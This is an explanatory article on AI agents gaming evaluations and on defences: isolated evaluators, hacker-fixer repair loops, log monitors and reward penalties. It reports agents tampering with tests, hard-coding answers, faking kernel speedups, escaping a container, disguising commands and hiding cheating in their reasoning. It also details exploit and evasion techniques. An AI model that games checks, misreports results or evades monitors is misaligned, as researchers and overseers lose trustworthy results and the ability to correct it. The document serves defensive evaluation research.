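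METR's November 2026 update should make its time-horizon measure less dependent on a handful of tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) adds harder tasks, on which public models reach horizons of up to 27 hours, and estimates that horizons double about every 3.6 months. The update also includes work that people have to judge. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that models designed new AI evaluations for METR's researchers, who found none of them useful. An agent cannot pass such a task by tampering with a scoring program, though it can still try to make bad work look good.

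Broader estimates of AI progress also depend on benchmark scores. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the public case for this estimate centres on an index of benchmark scores, and that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Gaming would exaggerate the acceleration only if it inflated recent scores more than older ones, and there is no public evidence that it did.

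High benchmark scores can overstate a model's usefulness even if the model never cheats. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from the research group Epoch AI. None of them, including the two at the top of Epoch's benchmark index, met the group's standard for its own employees.

### Results that survive stronger checks

Automated research also produces real progress, and the best evidence for it is results that someone other than the agent has checked. On the NanoGPT speedrun, for example, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5 both claimed progress, but METR's repeat runs confirmed a gain only from Claude Opus 4.8.

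Different checks expose different errors:

| Check | What it can expose | What can still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Review of the paper | Contradictions and implausible claims | Anything the agent left out |
| Audit of the logs and code | Substituted data and unreported experiments | The result may be luck |
| Repeated runs with a trusted evaluator | Luck and invented scores | The solution may exploit a leak in the test data |
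| Fresh test data | Memorised answers and leaks in the old data | The baseline may be unfairly weak |
| Computer-checked proof | A false step anywhere in the argument | The theorem may not be the one people wanted |

In the last and strictest check, a mathematician states a theorem in a formal language such as Lean, and the AI writes a proof in the same language. A program then checks that every step follows from earlier steps or accepted axioms. A proof that passes is valid even if the AI found it by a lucky guess, so no one has to trust the AI. AI systems have proved long-open conjectures this way.

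Epoch AI found that recent progress had accelerated most clearly in programming and mathematics, where computers can easily verify answers and developers can therefore use reinforcement learning. But testing a program is a much weaker check than verifying a proof, which covers every case in the theorem. A program can pass all its tests and still fail on an input nobody tried, so the hard-coded answers and special cases that coding agents produce can go undetected.

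An agent could still game a proof checker by proving an easier theorem than the intended one, or by adding the difficult step as an assumption. People therefore need to read the formal statement and the list of assumptions, but these are usually far shorter than the proof.

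## Keeping limits and evaluators out of the agent's reach

Agents usually game a metric through access that the pipeline's designers gave them, so designers can prevent much of the gaming by removing that access, without deciding what an agent intended. In an experiment like the AI Scientist's, the agent edits `experiment.py` to test a new way of training a model, each run is limited to two hours, and the agent compares its result with a stored baseline.

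### Rebuilding the two-hour experiment

The harness should launch each run in its own container, time it from outside, and shut down the whole container after 7,200 seconds. *CodeScientist* (2025) describes a research system that works this way, with the same two-hour limit, and keeps whatever files the experiment has saved by then. With this setup, the agent can't extend a run by editing a timeout inside `experiment.py`. It could still save a half-trained model and resume training in the next run, so each run should start without files from earlier ones. The harness will sometimes kill a legitimate experiment minutes before it finishes. Under *CodeScientist*'s prompt, the agent can avoid this by using less data and noting the change, without altering the procedure.

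The agent should be able to write only to the experiment code and an output folder. The harness can mount everything else read-only, including the stored baseline results. *MELD* (2026), which describes a team of research agents, also restores the protected scoring files before each validation. These measures stop an agent from changing the evaluator, but not from reading test labels and training on them, so the labels have to stay outside its container. The restriction adds almost no computing time, but the agent can no longer repair faults in shared code, such as the missing results folder that the AI Scientist kept fixing, and has to report them instead.

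Some experiments need more than two hours, so the agent should be able to request more time and give a reason. A person or a simple rule would decide. If the request is approved, the harness would raise the limit for that experiment and log the request, the decision and the new limit beside the result. The AI Scientist had no such procedure. If an agent could request more time but tampered with the clock anyway, the tampering would be much harder to excuse. However, logging does not make a longer run comparable with older ones, and an agent might request extra time only for the ideas it favours. Someone also has to answer the requests, unless a rule allows, for example, one doubling of the limit per idea.

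The score should come from a second container that the agent cannot reach. An image classifier, for example, can save its predictions as plain numbers, which the second container compares with the correct labels. The agent then cannot change its score by typing a number into a results file or editing a formula. *Stateless Language Agents* (2026) includes the instruction "candidate output is never a score". Evaluating a language model takes more care because the test text is also the answer. A program that has the whole text can report that it predicted every word, so the evaluator has to reveal the text piece by piece.

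The second container's isolation from the agent is worth testing. In *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?* (2026), the researchers place a secret string on the evaluator's server before every measurement run. The run starts only if the host machine can fetch the string and the agent cannot. Separate scoring adds running time, about 2% to 31% in Atinafu and Cohen's tests. Separate scoring also does not show whether correct predictions came from leaked answers.

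Whenever the limit changes, the harness should rerun the baseline under the new limit. In the earlier example with invented losses, a four-hour baseline reaches 1.45, so the agent's 1.47 is no longer an improvement. Sakana AI listed unfair comparisons with baselines among the faults of its own AI Scientist. The baseline also needs its own container. *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (Zhong, Segal and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that had been told to cheat. It found the reference program in memory and made it do useless calculations before each timed run, so the agent's own kernel appeared to be 93,862 times faster. Rerunning the baseline takes one run per limit, which many experiments can share, but it does not help if the baseline is badly tuned.

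Finally, the pipeline should freeze the code and test it on held-out data before anyone reports a result. *Scientist World* (2026) makes the finished method read-only before it creates the hidden evaluator from a clean copy. In *VibeTraining-Bench* (2026), the agent can request validation scores as it works, but it submits a single final candidate, which the evaluator tests once without giving feedback. The pipeline should also repeat the winning run with new seeds to check for luck. These checks will still miss a leak that also exists in the held-out data, for instance if the same patients appear in every part of a medical dataset.

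These final checks can take a lot of computing time. If the agent has run 20 two-hour experiments, for a total of 40 hours, repeating the winner and the baseline eight times each takes another 32 hours. After 100 experiments, the same check would add only 16% to the total.

### Why a sandbox is not enough

A sandbox limits what a program can do to the rest of the machine. In *AutoResearchClaw* (2026), each experiment runs in a disposable container with 8 gigabytes of memory, a time limit and, by default, no network access while it runs. The system also rejects code that calls certain functions that start other programs, which would probably have stopped the AI Scientist's relaunching script. But an agent inside a perfect sandbox can still train on the test images or write a false accuracy into its results file, because the sandbox protects the machine without checking the results.

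*Who Grades the Agent?* (Houlamy, Favretto and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the mechanism that enforces a boundary from the policy that sets what the agent may reach. In one attack it describes, the agent adds a file that changes every test outcome in a software project to "passed". The benchmark allows the agent to add files and then runs the tests with those files in place, so a stronger sandbox would enforce the same bad policy more reliably.

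Zheng, Di and colleagues (2026), in *BenchShield*, estimated how much each isolation measure would help by itself. They examined 419 episodes of reward hacking on tasks from three public benchmarks and worked out which ones each measure would have made impossible:

| Measure used alone | Exposed tasks it would have protected |
|---|---|
| Resource limits | None |
| A fresh environment for each trial | None |
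| Blocking network access | About 2% |
| Restricting system calls and privileges | About 2% |
| Read-only task files | About a third of those where agents could alter trusted files |
| An agent account with limited rights | About half of those where agents could read hidden material or alter trusted files |
| A separate environment for the evaluator | 82–95%, for each of four kinds of flaw |

A research pipeline still needs a time limit, because the limit is part of what makes two results comparable. The first row does not show otherwise, since these episodes were attacks on grading.

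Two kinds of flaw remained under every measure. Some evaluators treated a crash or malformed result as a pass, which designers can fix by counting any such failure against the submission. Others had criteria too weak to distinguish a real solution from a fake one, and isolating the evaluator does not solve this problem.

An agent can also compromise a separate evaluator through what it submits. Zheng and colleagues describe a theorem-proving task in which the evaluator rebuilt the whole project in its own environment. The agent's submission switched off Lean's central check, so an invalid proof received full marks. In another recurring flaw, evaluators opened submissions in a file format that can run code when loaded. An evaluator should therefore use its own settings and, where possible, accept only plain data.

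Sometimes the evaluator has to run the agent's code. Houlamy and colleagues built a framework called SplitBench for such tasks. Suppose the agent must extend a small programming language so that the expression `"abcdef"[::2]` returns "ace":

1. When the agent finishes, SplitBench copies only the files it changed in permitted folders.
2. A fresh environment runs the modified language on the expression and returns the output.
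3. A trusted program outside that environment, which alone holds the expected answer, checks whether the output is "ace".

The agent's code could take over the second environment and still have no information about which answer to return. Houlamy and colleagues used AI agents to convert 180 of 202 existing benchmark tasks to this design, at a median cost of about $10 each. SplitBench and the original evaluators agreed in 98.7% of 1,374 comparisons of the same work. Most disagreements arose because an agent had changed the test files or added broken ones.

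The researchers then told Claude Opus 5.5 to pass the tasks without solving them. Even when the model could read all the grading code except the expected answers, SplitBench rejected 126 of its 168 completed attempts. Of the 42 that passed, 33 exploited weak tests in the original tasks, and none came from a flaw in SplitBench itself. One task asked for the number of tokens in a dataset, but its test only checked that the right number appeared somewhere in the answer file. The model submitted a file containing every number below ten million.

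SplitBench cannot grade tasks with a speed target, because the agent's code controls the environment where it runs. Kernel-writing projects therefore still need the timing safeguards described earlier, including the check against the hardware's physical limits. They also need a secure sandbox, since agents in the OpenAI incident of July 2026 used a known Linux flaw to escape a container and take control of the host machine.

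### The hacker-fixer loop

Repairing weak tests by hand is slow when there are thousands of tasks. In June 2026, Zhong and colleagues published a way to automate the repairs. They first measured the problem by telling three leading models to cheat on 1,968 tasks from five benchmarks of command-line work, without showing them the evaluators' code. At least one model succeeded on 323 tasks, or 16%. This figure counts tasks that can be gamed and does not measure how often agents would game them unprompted.

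The repair loop uses three agents:

1. A hacker tries to get full marks without doing the task, with up to three attempts.
2. If it succeeds, a fixer studies the attack and changes the evaluator to block it.
3. A solver attempts the task honestly. If it passes, the change stays. Otherwise the loop discards the change and tells the fixer what went wrong.
4. The hacker attacks the new version, and the loop continues until the hacker fails or the budget of ten rounds runs out.

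The hacker can read the evaluator's code, which helps a weak model find flaws that a stronger one might find without seeing the code. Fixers also share repairs between tasks that use the same evaluation code. In the final evaluator for one KernelBench task, every repair came from work on other tasks.

Zhong and colleagues ran the loop with Gemini 3 Flash and tested the results against the stronger Gemini 3.1 Pro, which could not see the evaluators:

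| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| KernelBench: attacks using published exploits | 62% | 0% |
| KernelBench: attacks without hints | 76% | 0% |
| Terminal-Bench: attacks using published exploits | 50% | 39% |
| Terminal-Bench: attacks without hints | 39% | 17% |
| Terminal-Bench: honest attempts that pass | 76.1% | 65.2% |

The zeros for KernelBench do not rule out smaller false speedups. An attack counted as successful only if it produced a reported speedup of at least 12x, so a faked 3x speedup would have counted as a failure. This threshold is sensible for detecting blatant cheating, but in research a false gain of a few per cent can be enough to mislead.

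The KernelBench figures also depend on a later correction. To save money, the researchers had replaced the solver with a fixed reference solution, which never used PyTorch's standard tool for loading custom kernels. The fixers blocked that tool along with the exploits, and the reference solution still passed. In a late round, the fixer tested a sample solution that used the tool and narrowed the block when the sample failed, but in the following rounds it copied the broader block back from other tasks. The final evaluator therefore rejected every honest solution along with every attack in the test. One more call to the fixer, with an example of a rejected honest solution, raised the honest pass rate to 98% for Gemini and 92% for Claude Opus 4.7, and the attacks still failed.

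### Hardening against stronger models

In October 2026, much of the same team combined the loop with a separate environment for the evaluator in *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (Zeng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026). They ask whether a weaker model can prepare evaluators for a stronger one, which matters because designers have to build evaluators before they can test them on next year's models.

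The new version first copies only the agent's expected output files into a clean environment for scoring. The fixer can then change the list of files as well as the evaluator. A repair has to pass three checks. A reviewer looks for changes to what the task requires, the evaluator replays known honest solutions, and a new solver tries the task without help.

GPT-5.6 Luna ran the loop on 102 Terminal-Bench tasks, and stronger models then attacked them. These are the results for Claude Opus 5, as shares of all attempts:

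| Evaluator | Honest attempts that pass | Attacks without hints | Attacks using published exploits | Attacks with the evaluator's code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 93.1% | 69.9% | 95.4% | 99.3% |
| Separate environment | 94.4% | 30.1% | 18.3% | 96.1% |
| Separate environment and repair loop | 91.2% | 12.1% | 5.2% | 63.1% |

Separation provides most of the protection against published exploits, many of which replace a program that the evaluator is about to use. It barely helps against an attacker who can read the evaluator's code and look for a weak test. The repair loop helps against that kind of attacker, but Opus 5 still got past the evaluator on 72% of the tasks when given three attempts at each.

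For KernelBench, the corresponding rate after hardening was 81% of attempts. This is compatible with the zero from June, which was for attackers who could not read the code. Designers should hide the evaluator's code where possible, and should not rely on the lower rates if the agent can read it. In *autoresearch*, for example, the agent starts by reading the file that contains the evaluation function.

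SplitBench did better against attackers who had the evaluator's code, rejecting 75% of their attempts. The tasks and models were different, but where the expected answers are kept could also explain some of the gap. SplitBench keeps them out of the environment that runs the agent's code, while Zeng and colleagues' evaluators may run that code in the same environment as the answers.

Alternating attacks and repairs worked better than collecting many attacks and fixing them all at once, because each repair changes which attack is easiest. In one KernelBench task, the hacker first overwrote the saved reference outputs with zeros and submitted zeros to match. After several repairs, it returned correct answers during the correctness check and zeros during timing. When the fixer had the evaluator check the timed outputs too, the hacker computed the answer once and reused it. The fixer then supplied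 new inputs for every run, and the next three attacks failed.

The loop cost roughly $1.45 per task on Terminal-Bench and $4.42 on KernelBench, excluding some model calls. At that price, a research group could reasonably run it on its own evaluator before a long search.

The two papers give different figures for how many tasks were originally affected, though either figure supports the case for repair. Both report 3,632 successful hacks from what appears to be the same audit, but the October paper places them in 409 of 1,860 tasks, or 22%. Both count 238 affected tasks from SETA, a collection of automatically generated tasks. The whole difference is in the Terminal-Bench family, where the count rose from 85 to 171, so the researchers may have changed how they handled duplicate tasks.

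### Advice from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation

In late 2025, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a part of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) that tests AI models for the government, searched the logs of its own evaluations for cheating. Hamin and Edelman, in *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, report that in at least 4.8% of logs on one cybersecurity benchmark, models succeeded by cheating, crashing a server instead of exploiting the specified weakness. On two other benchmarks, each kind of cheating accounted for 0.1% to 0.3% of logs.

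CAISI separates solution contamination, in which the model finds the answer, from grader gaming, in which it exploits the scoring. NIST's *Background* to the advice argues that a measurement is invalid if the solution violates the evaluator's intent, whether or not the model understood that intent. By this standard, a researcher should exclude a four-hour run from a two-hour comparison whether the agent was cheating or debugging.

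NIST's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* recommends that evaluators:

- prevent agents from editing files used in scoring, or reset those files before scoring;
- add hidden checks, such as tests with different values from the ones the agent can see;
- remove material that gives away solutions, including a project's later version history;
- limit internet access to what the task needs;
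- put all the rules they will enforce in the prompt, and no others;
- review the records of what agents did, and discard or fail runs that broke the rules.

CAISI now runs its coding evaluations offline, but its cybersecurity evaluations let agents install software and visit approved sites, because testing agents with no network access would understate what they can do. A workable compromise for research pipelines, used in *AutoResearchClaw*, is to keep the network on while the agent installs software and downloads data, then turn it off during the experiment.

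Rules can also be too strict. CAISI once forbade agents to look up any additional information about a software vulnerability, although a human investigator would normally download the program's source code. The revised rule lets agents download the source code but forbids them to look up published analyses and attacks. The clearer rules also reduced false alarms when CAISI reviewed the logs.

### Rejected honest work and unforeseen exploits

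Stricter evaluators also reject some honest solutions. On Terminal-Bench, Zhong and colleagues' repairs lowered the pass rate for honest solutions by 11 percentage points. In one task, the agent had to debug a logistic regression, a simple statistical model. The fixer added a test that compared the program's calculations with a reference. The test caught agents that faked a successful result, but it also rejected honest programs that added a standard technique to reduce overfitting.

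Better checks on the repairs avoid much of this loss. In Zeng and colleagues' tests with Opus 5, the honest pass rate fell to 71% without the three checks, but it fell by only about two points with all of them. The loss was larger on SETA, at five points for Opus 5 and eight for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

Strict checks are harder to get right in research than in these benchmarks. Replaying old solutions shows whether a check wrongly rejects methods that someone has already tried, and running a new solver does the same for methods that a fairly weak model can find. Neither can show whether the check would reject an idea that nobody has had before, which is what a research agent is supposed to produce. When a strict check rejects a promising result, the pipeline should therefore pass it to a person instead of automatically scoring it zero.

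The objection also holds that no fixed evaluator can anticipate every exploit. Zhong and colleagues accept this, since their loop repairs only the exploits its hacker finds. They also describe a task that no test inside its container can check. The agent has to overwrite a file several times before deleting it, so that nobody can recover the contents, but an ordinary deletion looks the same from inside the container.

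This is a strong argument against relying on checks for particular tricks, but a much weaker one against measures that remove access. A harness that stops the container after two hours enforces the limit however the agent tries to get more time. The agent's edits to its own copy of the evaluator, including edits nobody has thought of, do not affect a clean copy. Held-out data also exposes memorised answers wherever the agent found them.

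In some cases, neither kind of measure is enough. One SplitBench task was to add a set of rolling statistics to narwhals, a data library. The attacking agent wrote none of them and instead passed the calls to pandas, a library that already has these functions. Every output was correct, and only someone who read the code could tell that the agent had not done the work.

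## Finding gaming in logs and results

A long search can produce hundreds of runs with hundreds of commands in each, too many for a team to read in full. Researchers therefore need faster checks to decide which runs an expert should read.

### Implausible scores and changed files

The easiest check is to look for scores that seem too good. For GPU kernels, the hardware's limits determine which scores are impossible, but in most other research someone has to judge from earlier results which scores are implausible. Screening by score finds blatant, successful gaming, but it misses failed attempts and false gains small enough to look ordinary. It also does not work on tasks scored only as pass or fail, so METR had a language model read o3's runs on HCAST.

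METR compared two methods of finding gaming, score screening and a monitor, on a set of RE-Bench runs by an older model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The monitor was only a simple prompt to Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Together the methods found five real cases of gaming. Both found two, the monitor alone found another two, and score screening alone found one. Ecologists estimate an animal population from two separate surveys by multiplying the two counts and dividing by the number of animals found in both. Here that gives 3 × 4 ÷ 2 = 6, which suggests that both methods missed one case. The estimate assumes that the methods miss cases independently, and five cases are too few to make it reliable, but METR also thought it might have significantly undercounted. Both methods raised so many false alarms that METR used them only to select runs for people to review.

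Comparing protected files with clean copies shows for certain whether a file changed, but not why. It finds nothing if the agent leaves those files alone and writes the test answers directly into its own program.

### Held-out tests, file checks and model judges

In *EVILGENIE*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) tried three automated methods of detecting gaming on the same solutions. They gave 154 hard programming problems to the agents Codex, Claude Code and Google's Gemini CLI. Each agent could read and edit the test cases and the script that ran them. The researchers held back 30% of the tests for each problem, up to ten, and people reviewed the solutions that any method flagged.

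- **Held-out tests** flagged 14 solutions that passed all the visible tests but failed a hidden one. Seven were gaming, and three were crude shortcuts, such as printing 0 for every large input. The other four were honest programs that were too slow or missed an unusual case. Three more shortcuts by Claude Code passed every hidden test. This method also missed attempts at hard-coding that failed even the visible tests.
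- **File checks** flagged six runs, all by Gemini CLI. In five, the agent deleted the test script after its solution had passed, apparently to tidy up. In the sixth, it edited the script and removed the time limit on the tests, although its solution was correct and did not need the change.
- **Model judges** read the problem and the final program. On ordinary problems, GPT-5 raised one false alarm and missed no known case. It did worse on nine problems with faulty tests, where it missed two cases and raised two false alarms.

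One of the faulty problems has many correct answers, but its test accepts only the pair (20250126, 1). An agent can hardly pass without hard-coding that pair, and people could reasonably disagree about whether that is cheating.

Gabor and colleagues concluded that held-out tests added little to a good judge, but that may hold only for short, self-contained programs like these. They also only spot-checked the solutions that no method had flagged, so GPT-5 may have missed cases that the other methods missed too. Held-out tests are still useful as a first filter because they take little compute and a persuasive comment in an agent's code cannot change their results.

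### Exploits that record their own use

Researchers can also plant an exploit and see whether an agent uses it. Roth and colleagues did this with their `admin/` folders, and their grading script collected the access logs after the agent finished. Across all models and warnings, agents opened at least one planted file in 359 of the 2,183 completed runs, or 16.4%. They opened the tests in 339 runs and the solution in 222.

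Each of these alarms is triggered by an actual file access and does not depend on a judge's opinion, but someone still has to interpret it. In one run, Claude Opus 5 had to crack an archive's password. It opened the reference solution to see which method to use, reasoned that this was different from looking up the answer, and then cracked the password with that method.

A research pipeline could use a decoy file of test labels in the same way. If some of the labels are deliberately wrong, predictions that repeat those errors would show that the agent used the file and didn't just open it. The method fails if the agent recognises the decoy, which is a growing concern with models that are good at noticing when they are being tested.

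### HackBench's test of monitors

Rules and traps catch only the gaming that someone has anticipated. To find the rest, a person or a model has to read the record of what the agent did. HackBench, the source of the gaming categories described earlier, tests how well models do this.

Li and colleagues numbered every command in the 169 trajectories, 41 with natural gaming and 128 with inserted hacks, and asked eight models to list the commands that were part of a hack. The median trajectory has more than a million characters, and only one of its 264 commands belongs to the hack. The benchmark uses three measures:

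precision = correct flags ÷ all flags

recall = correct flags ÷ all hacking commands

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Suppose a trajectory contains four hacking commands, and a monitor flags five commands, three of them correctly. Its precision is 3 ÷ 5, or 60%, and its recall is 3 ÷ 4, or 75%. Its F1 is 2 × 0.60 × 0.75 ÷ 1.35, or about 67%. A monitor that flags every command will have low precision, and one that flags only the most obvious command will have low recall, so neither will get a high F1.

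Li and colleagues calculated the three measures for each trajectory and then averaged them:

| Monitor | F1 | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 64.88 | 69.68 | 72.64 |
| Muse Wonder | 61.47 | 67.87 | 64.98 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 52.99 | 54.84 | 68.55 |
| Kimi K3 | 52.66 | 56.55 | 54.10 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 52.47 | 58.72 | 54.59 |
| GPT-5.5 | 50.90 | 55.20 | 57.87 |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 39.03 | 44.71 | 38.39 |
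| GLM-5.2 | 32.33 | 37.40 | 32.96 |

Claude Opus 5's average F1 is lower than both its average precision and its average recall because in some trajectories one was high and the other low, which gives a low F1.

In at least half of the trajectories, only one command counts as correct, so a monitor that flags the command next to it scores zero, even though a person sent to that part of the log would probably still find the hack.

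The inserted hacks make the results harder to interpret. GLM-5.2 wrote the hacking commands and adjusted the later outputs. Two other models checked the results, and people resolved the cases where those two disagreed. This gives reliable labels, but the commands interrupt the work of an agent that had no plan to cheat. A monitor might detect the interruption, which would make the test too easy, or it might miss a hack because nothing in the earlier reasoning leads up to it. The natural hacks have a different bias because GPT-5.6 Sol selected the candidates, so any gaming that model missed is absent from the benchmark.

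Every trajectory in HackBench contains a hack, so the benchmark cannot measure how often a monitor would flag an honest run. False alarms can overwhelm reviewers when gaming is rare. Gabor and colleagues cite a METR study in which GPT-5 gamed 18 of 789 runs. The monitor had a false-positive rate of 4.6% and a false-negative rate of 16.7%. At those rates, it would catch 15 of the 18 gamed runs but also flag about 35 honest ones, so about 70% of its flags would be false.

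### Cheating and honest failure

An incompetent agent can look like a dishonest one, because both may report more progress than they have made. In *Hacking or Just Failing?*, Kezendirane (2026) built a task to test whether monitors can tell them apart. The agent had to match orders to delivery records, and its score was the share of orders on its list that it had marked complete. It could inflate the score by removing unfinished orders from the list or by marking them complete without evidence. To label a run, Kezendirane replayed the agent's actions, reversed the effect of the suspicious ones and checked whether the score fell, which would show that those actions had inflated it.

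| Monitor | Exploit attempts caught | Honest failures flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, first prompt | 13 of 14 | 20 of 35 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, second prompt | 4 of 14 | 0 of 35 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, second prompt | 9 of 14 | 1 of 35 |
| Two fixed rules | 14 of 14 | 1 of 35 |

Changing the small model's prompt reduced one kind of error but increased the other. Gemini was better at telling gamed attempts from legitimate ones, though 14 attempts are too few for a precise comparison. The rules did best because they covered exactly the two tricks the researcher had in mind.

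Kezendirane then scripted a third trick that neither the rules nor the prompts mentioned. The agent completed extra orders that were not part of the task and added them to its list, turning, for example, two finished orders out of four into four out of six. Gemini usually described this correctly but never called it manipulation in 30 runs. In a repeat test, the small model flagged all 25 runs, but its explanations described actions the agent had never taken. A reviewer therefore has to check the commands behind a flag rather than rely on the monitor's explanation.

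Some monitors also perform worse on long logs. *The Oversight Gap* (2026) tested seven monitors on sessions of 2 to 64 turns. Two that were nearly perfect on short sessions were barely better than chance on long ones, and their results on short sessions did not predict the drop.

### Reasoning and expert review

Monitors do better when they can read the agent's reasoning, or chain of thought. In *Terminal Wrench* (2026), a dataset of exploits, researchers set a monitor's threshold so that it flagged 5% of honest runs. The monitor caught 82% of the exploits when it had the full log, but only 44% when the researchers removed the agent's commentary and left the commands and outputs. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* also found that monitors that saw only actions and outputs did far worse than monitors that saw the reasoning.

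However, agents do not always reveal gaming in their reasoning. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) trained coding models under prompts that discouraged or prohibited gaming. The models often hid or disguised their gaming in their reasoning, although nothing in the training rewarded concealment. One model could still identify the tricks as cheating but described its own use of them as a way to prevent cheating. A monitor should therefore read the code as well as the reasoning.

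The hardest cases need an expert. METR found that gaming is easy to recognise when an agent states its strategy, but otherwise recognising it may take close reading and a good knowledge of the task, as with the brittle speedups that the NanoGPT maintainer rejected. Because experts are scarce, their review usually comes last. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a system that starts with probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's internal activations, and then uses a model-based reviewer, an investigating agent and an automated investigation. People respond to the results. Experts should also read a random sample of unflagged runs so that the team can learn what its monitors miss.

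### Why penalties can teach concealment

A developer who catches a model gaming its training tasks can penalise it, but the model may then learn to hide the gaming. The first strong evidence of this came from OpenAI researchers, in *Monitoring reasoning models for misbehavior and the risks of promoting obfuscation* (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, 2025). They trained a reasoning model on coding tasks and penalised it whenever a second model found signs of cheating in its reasoning. According to *Fixed or just hidden?* (Hochberg, 2026), the penalised model was more capable and better aligned after limited training, but after prolonged training it still cheated and its reasoning no longer revealed the intent.

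Hochberg explains why this can happen with a small mathematical model. Successful work earns a reward of 1, and so does undetected cheating. Any cheating costs k, and hiding it costs a further c. The monitor detects open cheating with probability d_O and hidden cheating with probability d_K, and a detected cheat earns no reward. The average payoffs are

open cheating: 1 − d_O − k

hidden cheating: 1 − d_K − c − k

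Hidden cheating pays more than open cheating whenever

d_O − d_K > c,

that is, whenever hiding reduces the risk of detection by more than it costs. If the task has no honest solution, the model can also give up and earn nothing. The penalty then stops the cheating only if hidden cheating pays less than zero, which requires d_K > 1 − c − k.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a monitor catches 90% of open cheating and 30% of hidden cheating. Cheating earns a reward of 1 unless it is caught, but the act of cheating lowers the payoff by 0.05 and hiding it lowers the payoff by another 0.05. Open cheating then earns 0.05 on average and hidden cheating earns 0.60. On an impossible task, the monitor would have to catch more than 90% of hidden cheating to make it unprofitable. The penalty can work on easier tasks. If honest success is worth 0.80 after subtracting the effort, the model does best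 to work honestly when its chance of success is above 75%, and to cheat secretly when it is lower. The penalty therefore fails on the tasks where the model is most tempted to cheat. Hochberg's conditions follow from the assumptions, but nobody has measured these quantities in a real language model.

Several newer experiments are more favourable to penalties. *hacktrace* (2026) trained a small model on coding problems and subtracted the monitor's suspicion score, from 0 to 1, multiplied by a weight. Without the penalty, 82–91% of the solutions that passed the visible tests were cheats. The share fell to 1–5% with a weight of 2 or 10, but only to 30–39% with a weight of 1. A passing solution scores 1 and a failure scores 0, so at a weight of 1 a passing cheat still does better than an honest failure unless its suspicion score is 1. Training lasted only 120 steps, so the experiment does not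 rule out the late concealment that Baker and colleagues found. *Countdown-Code* (2026) also found that penalties reduced gaming without harming real performance, but they required some access to the true reward or to which solutions were hacks.

Hochberg reanalysed a larger set of published runs, in which researchers had penalised coding models when probes detected signs of deception. A gap of more than 30 percentage points between the pass rates on visible tests and on all tests suggested gaming. Such gaps appeared in 72% of runs without a penalty and in 14% of runs with the strongest penalty. However, of the 119 penalised runs (out of 266) that ended with low probe scores, 75 still had a gap of more than ten points. The penalty helped, but a low score on the probe used in training was poor evidence that a particular model had stopped gaming.

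A second monitor that is not used in training gives better evidence. Suppose the training monitor catches 30% of hidden cheating and the independent one catches 80%. If the training monitor flags 6% of runs and the independent one flags 16%, then about 20% of runs contain hidden cheating, because (16 − 6) ÷ (80 − 30) = 0.2. This estimate works only if the monitors are equally good at detecting open cheating and do not flag honest runs. The researcher also needs independently checked examples to estimate the detection rates.

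Developers can also accidentally apply training pressure to a model's reasoning. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* reports that a technical error exposed about 8% of chains of thought to the reward function, affecting Claude Mythos, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. OpenAI disclosed similar accidents with several models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking. OpenAI found no clear decline in monitors' ability to read those models' reasoning, but it could not rule out effects that are harder to measure.

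### Repairing the exploit instead

METR suggested using the monitor to find exploits and then fixing the scoring program, without punishing the AI. In Hochberg's model, this removes the reward for cheating whether or not anyone detects it, so the AI gains nothing by hiding it. Automated methods such as the hacker-fixer loop make repairs easier. But developers can repair only the flaws they know about, so the remaining exploits may be the ones their monitors cannot detect.

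Developers could also reward a model for correctly reporting that a task is impossible. With the figures above, this reward would have to be more than 0.60 to exceed what the model could expect from hidden cheating. They would also have to check some of the reports, since a model might otherwise call any difficult task impossible. According to Hochberg, OpenAI is introducing such rewards after the Hugging Face attack. It also leaves training rewards unchanged for runs that its misalignment monitors flag, to avoid teaching models to evade the monitors.

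A research team can face a similar problem without training a model. If its harness discards every flagged solution and keeps the best of the rest, the search will favour false gains that the monitor misses. After finding an exploit, the team should therefore repair the evaluator and rescore earlier solutions, including the current best.

### What to keep and disclose

The harness should write the logs somewhere the agent cannot change them. During the July 2026 attack, OpenAI's agents wrongly expected the benchmark's scorer to audit their transcripts. Hochberg reports that the agents disguised some of their commands in about 7% of the transcripts investigators examined. None of the attempts OpenAI observed altered the logs that its own graders and monitors read.

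A team that reports an automated result should keep and, where possible, publish these records:

| Record | What to include | What it lets others check |
|---|---|---|
| Logs | Commands, outputs, code changes and any available reasoning | How the agent obtained the score |
| Failed runs | Crashes, timeouts, discarded ideas and the total number of attempts | How much the team selected from noise |
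| Limit changes | The old and new limits, the reason and the affected runs | Whether the baseline had the same limit |
| Repeat results | Every repeat of the winner and the baseline, including bad ones | Whether the gain is larger than the noise |
| Suspected gaming | What reviewers found, and which runs the team removed or repeated | Whether the same flaw affected other results |

Outsiders can check some of a model's reasoning even if the company is unwilling to publish all of it. In 2025 METR gave OpenAI a classifier to run on o3's hidden reasoning from 2,752 of METR's queries. OpenAI returned the 15 most suspicious examples and ten chosen at random from the rest, and METR confirmed that the flagged examples contained reasoning about gaming.

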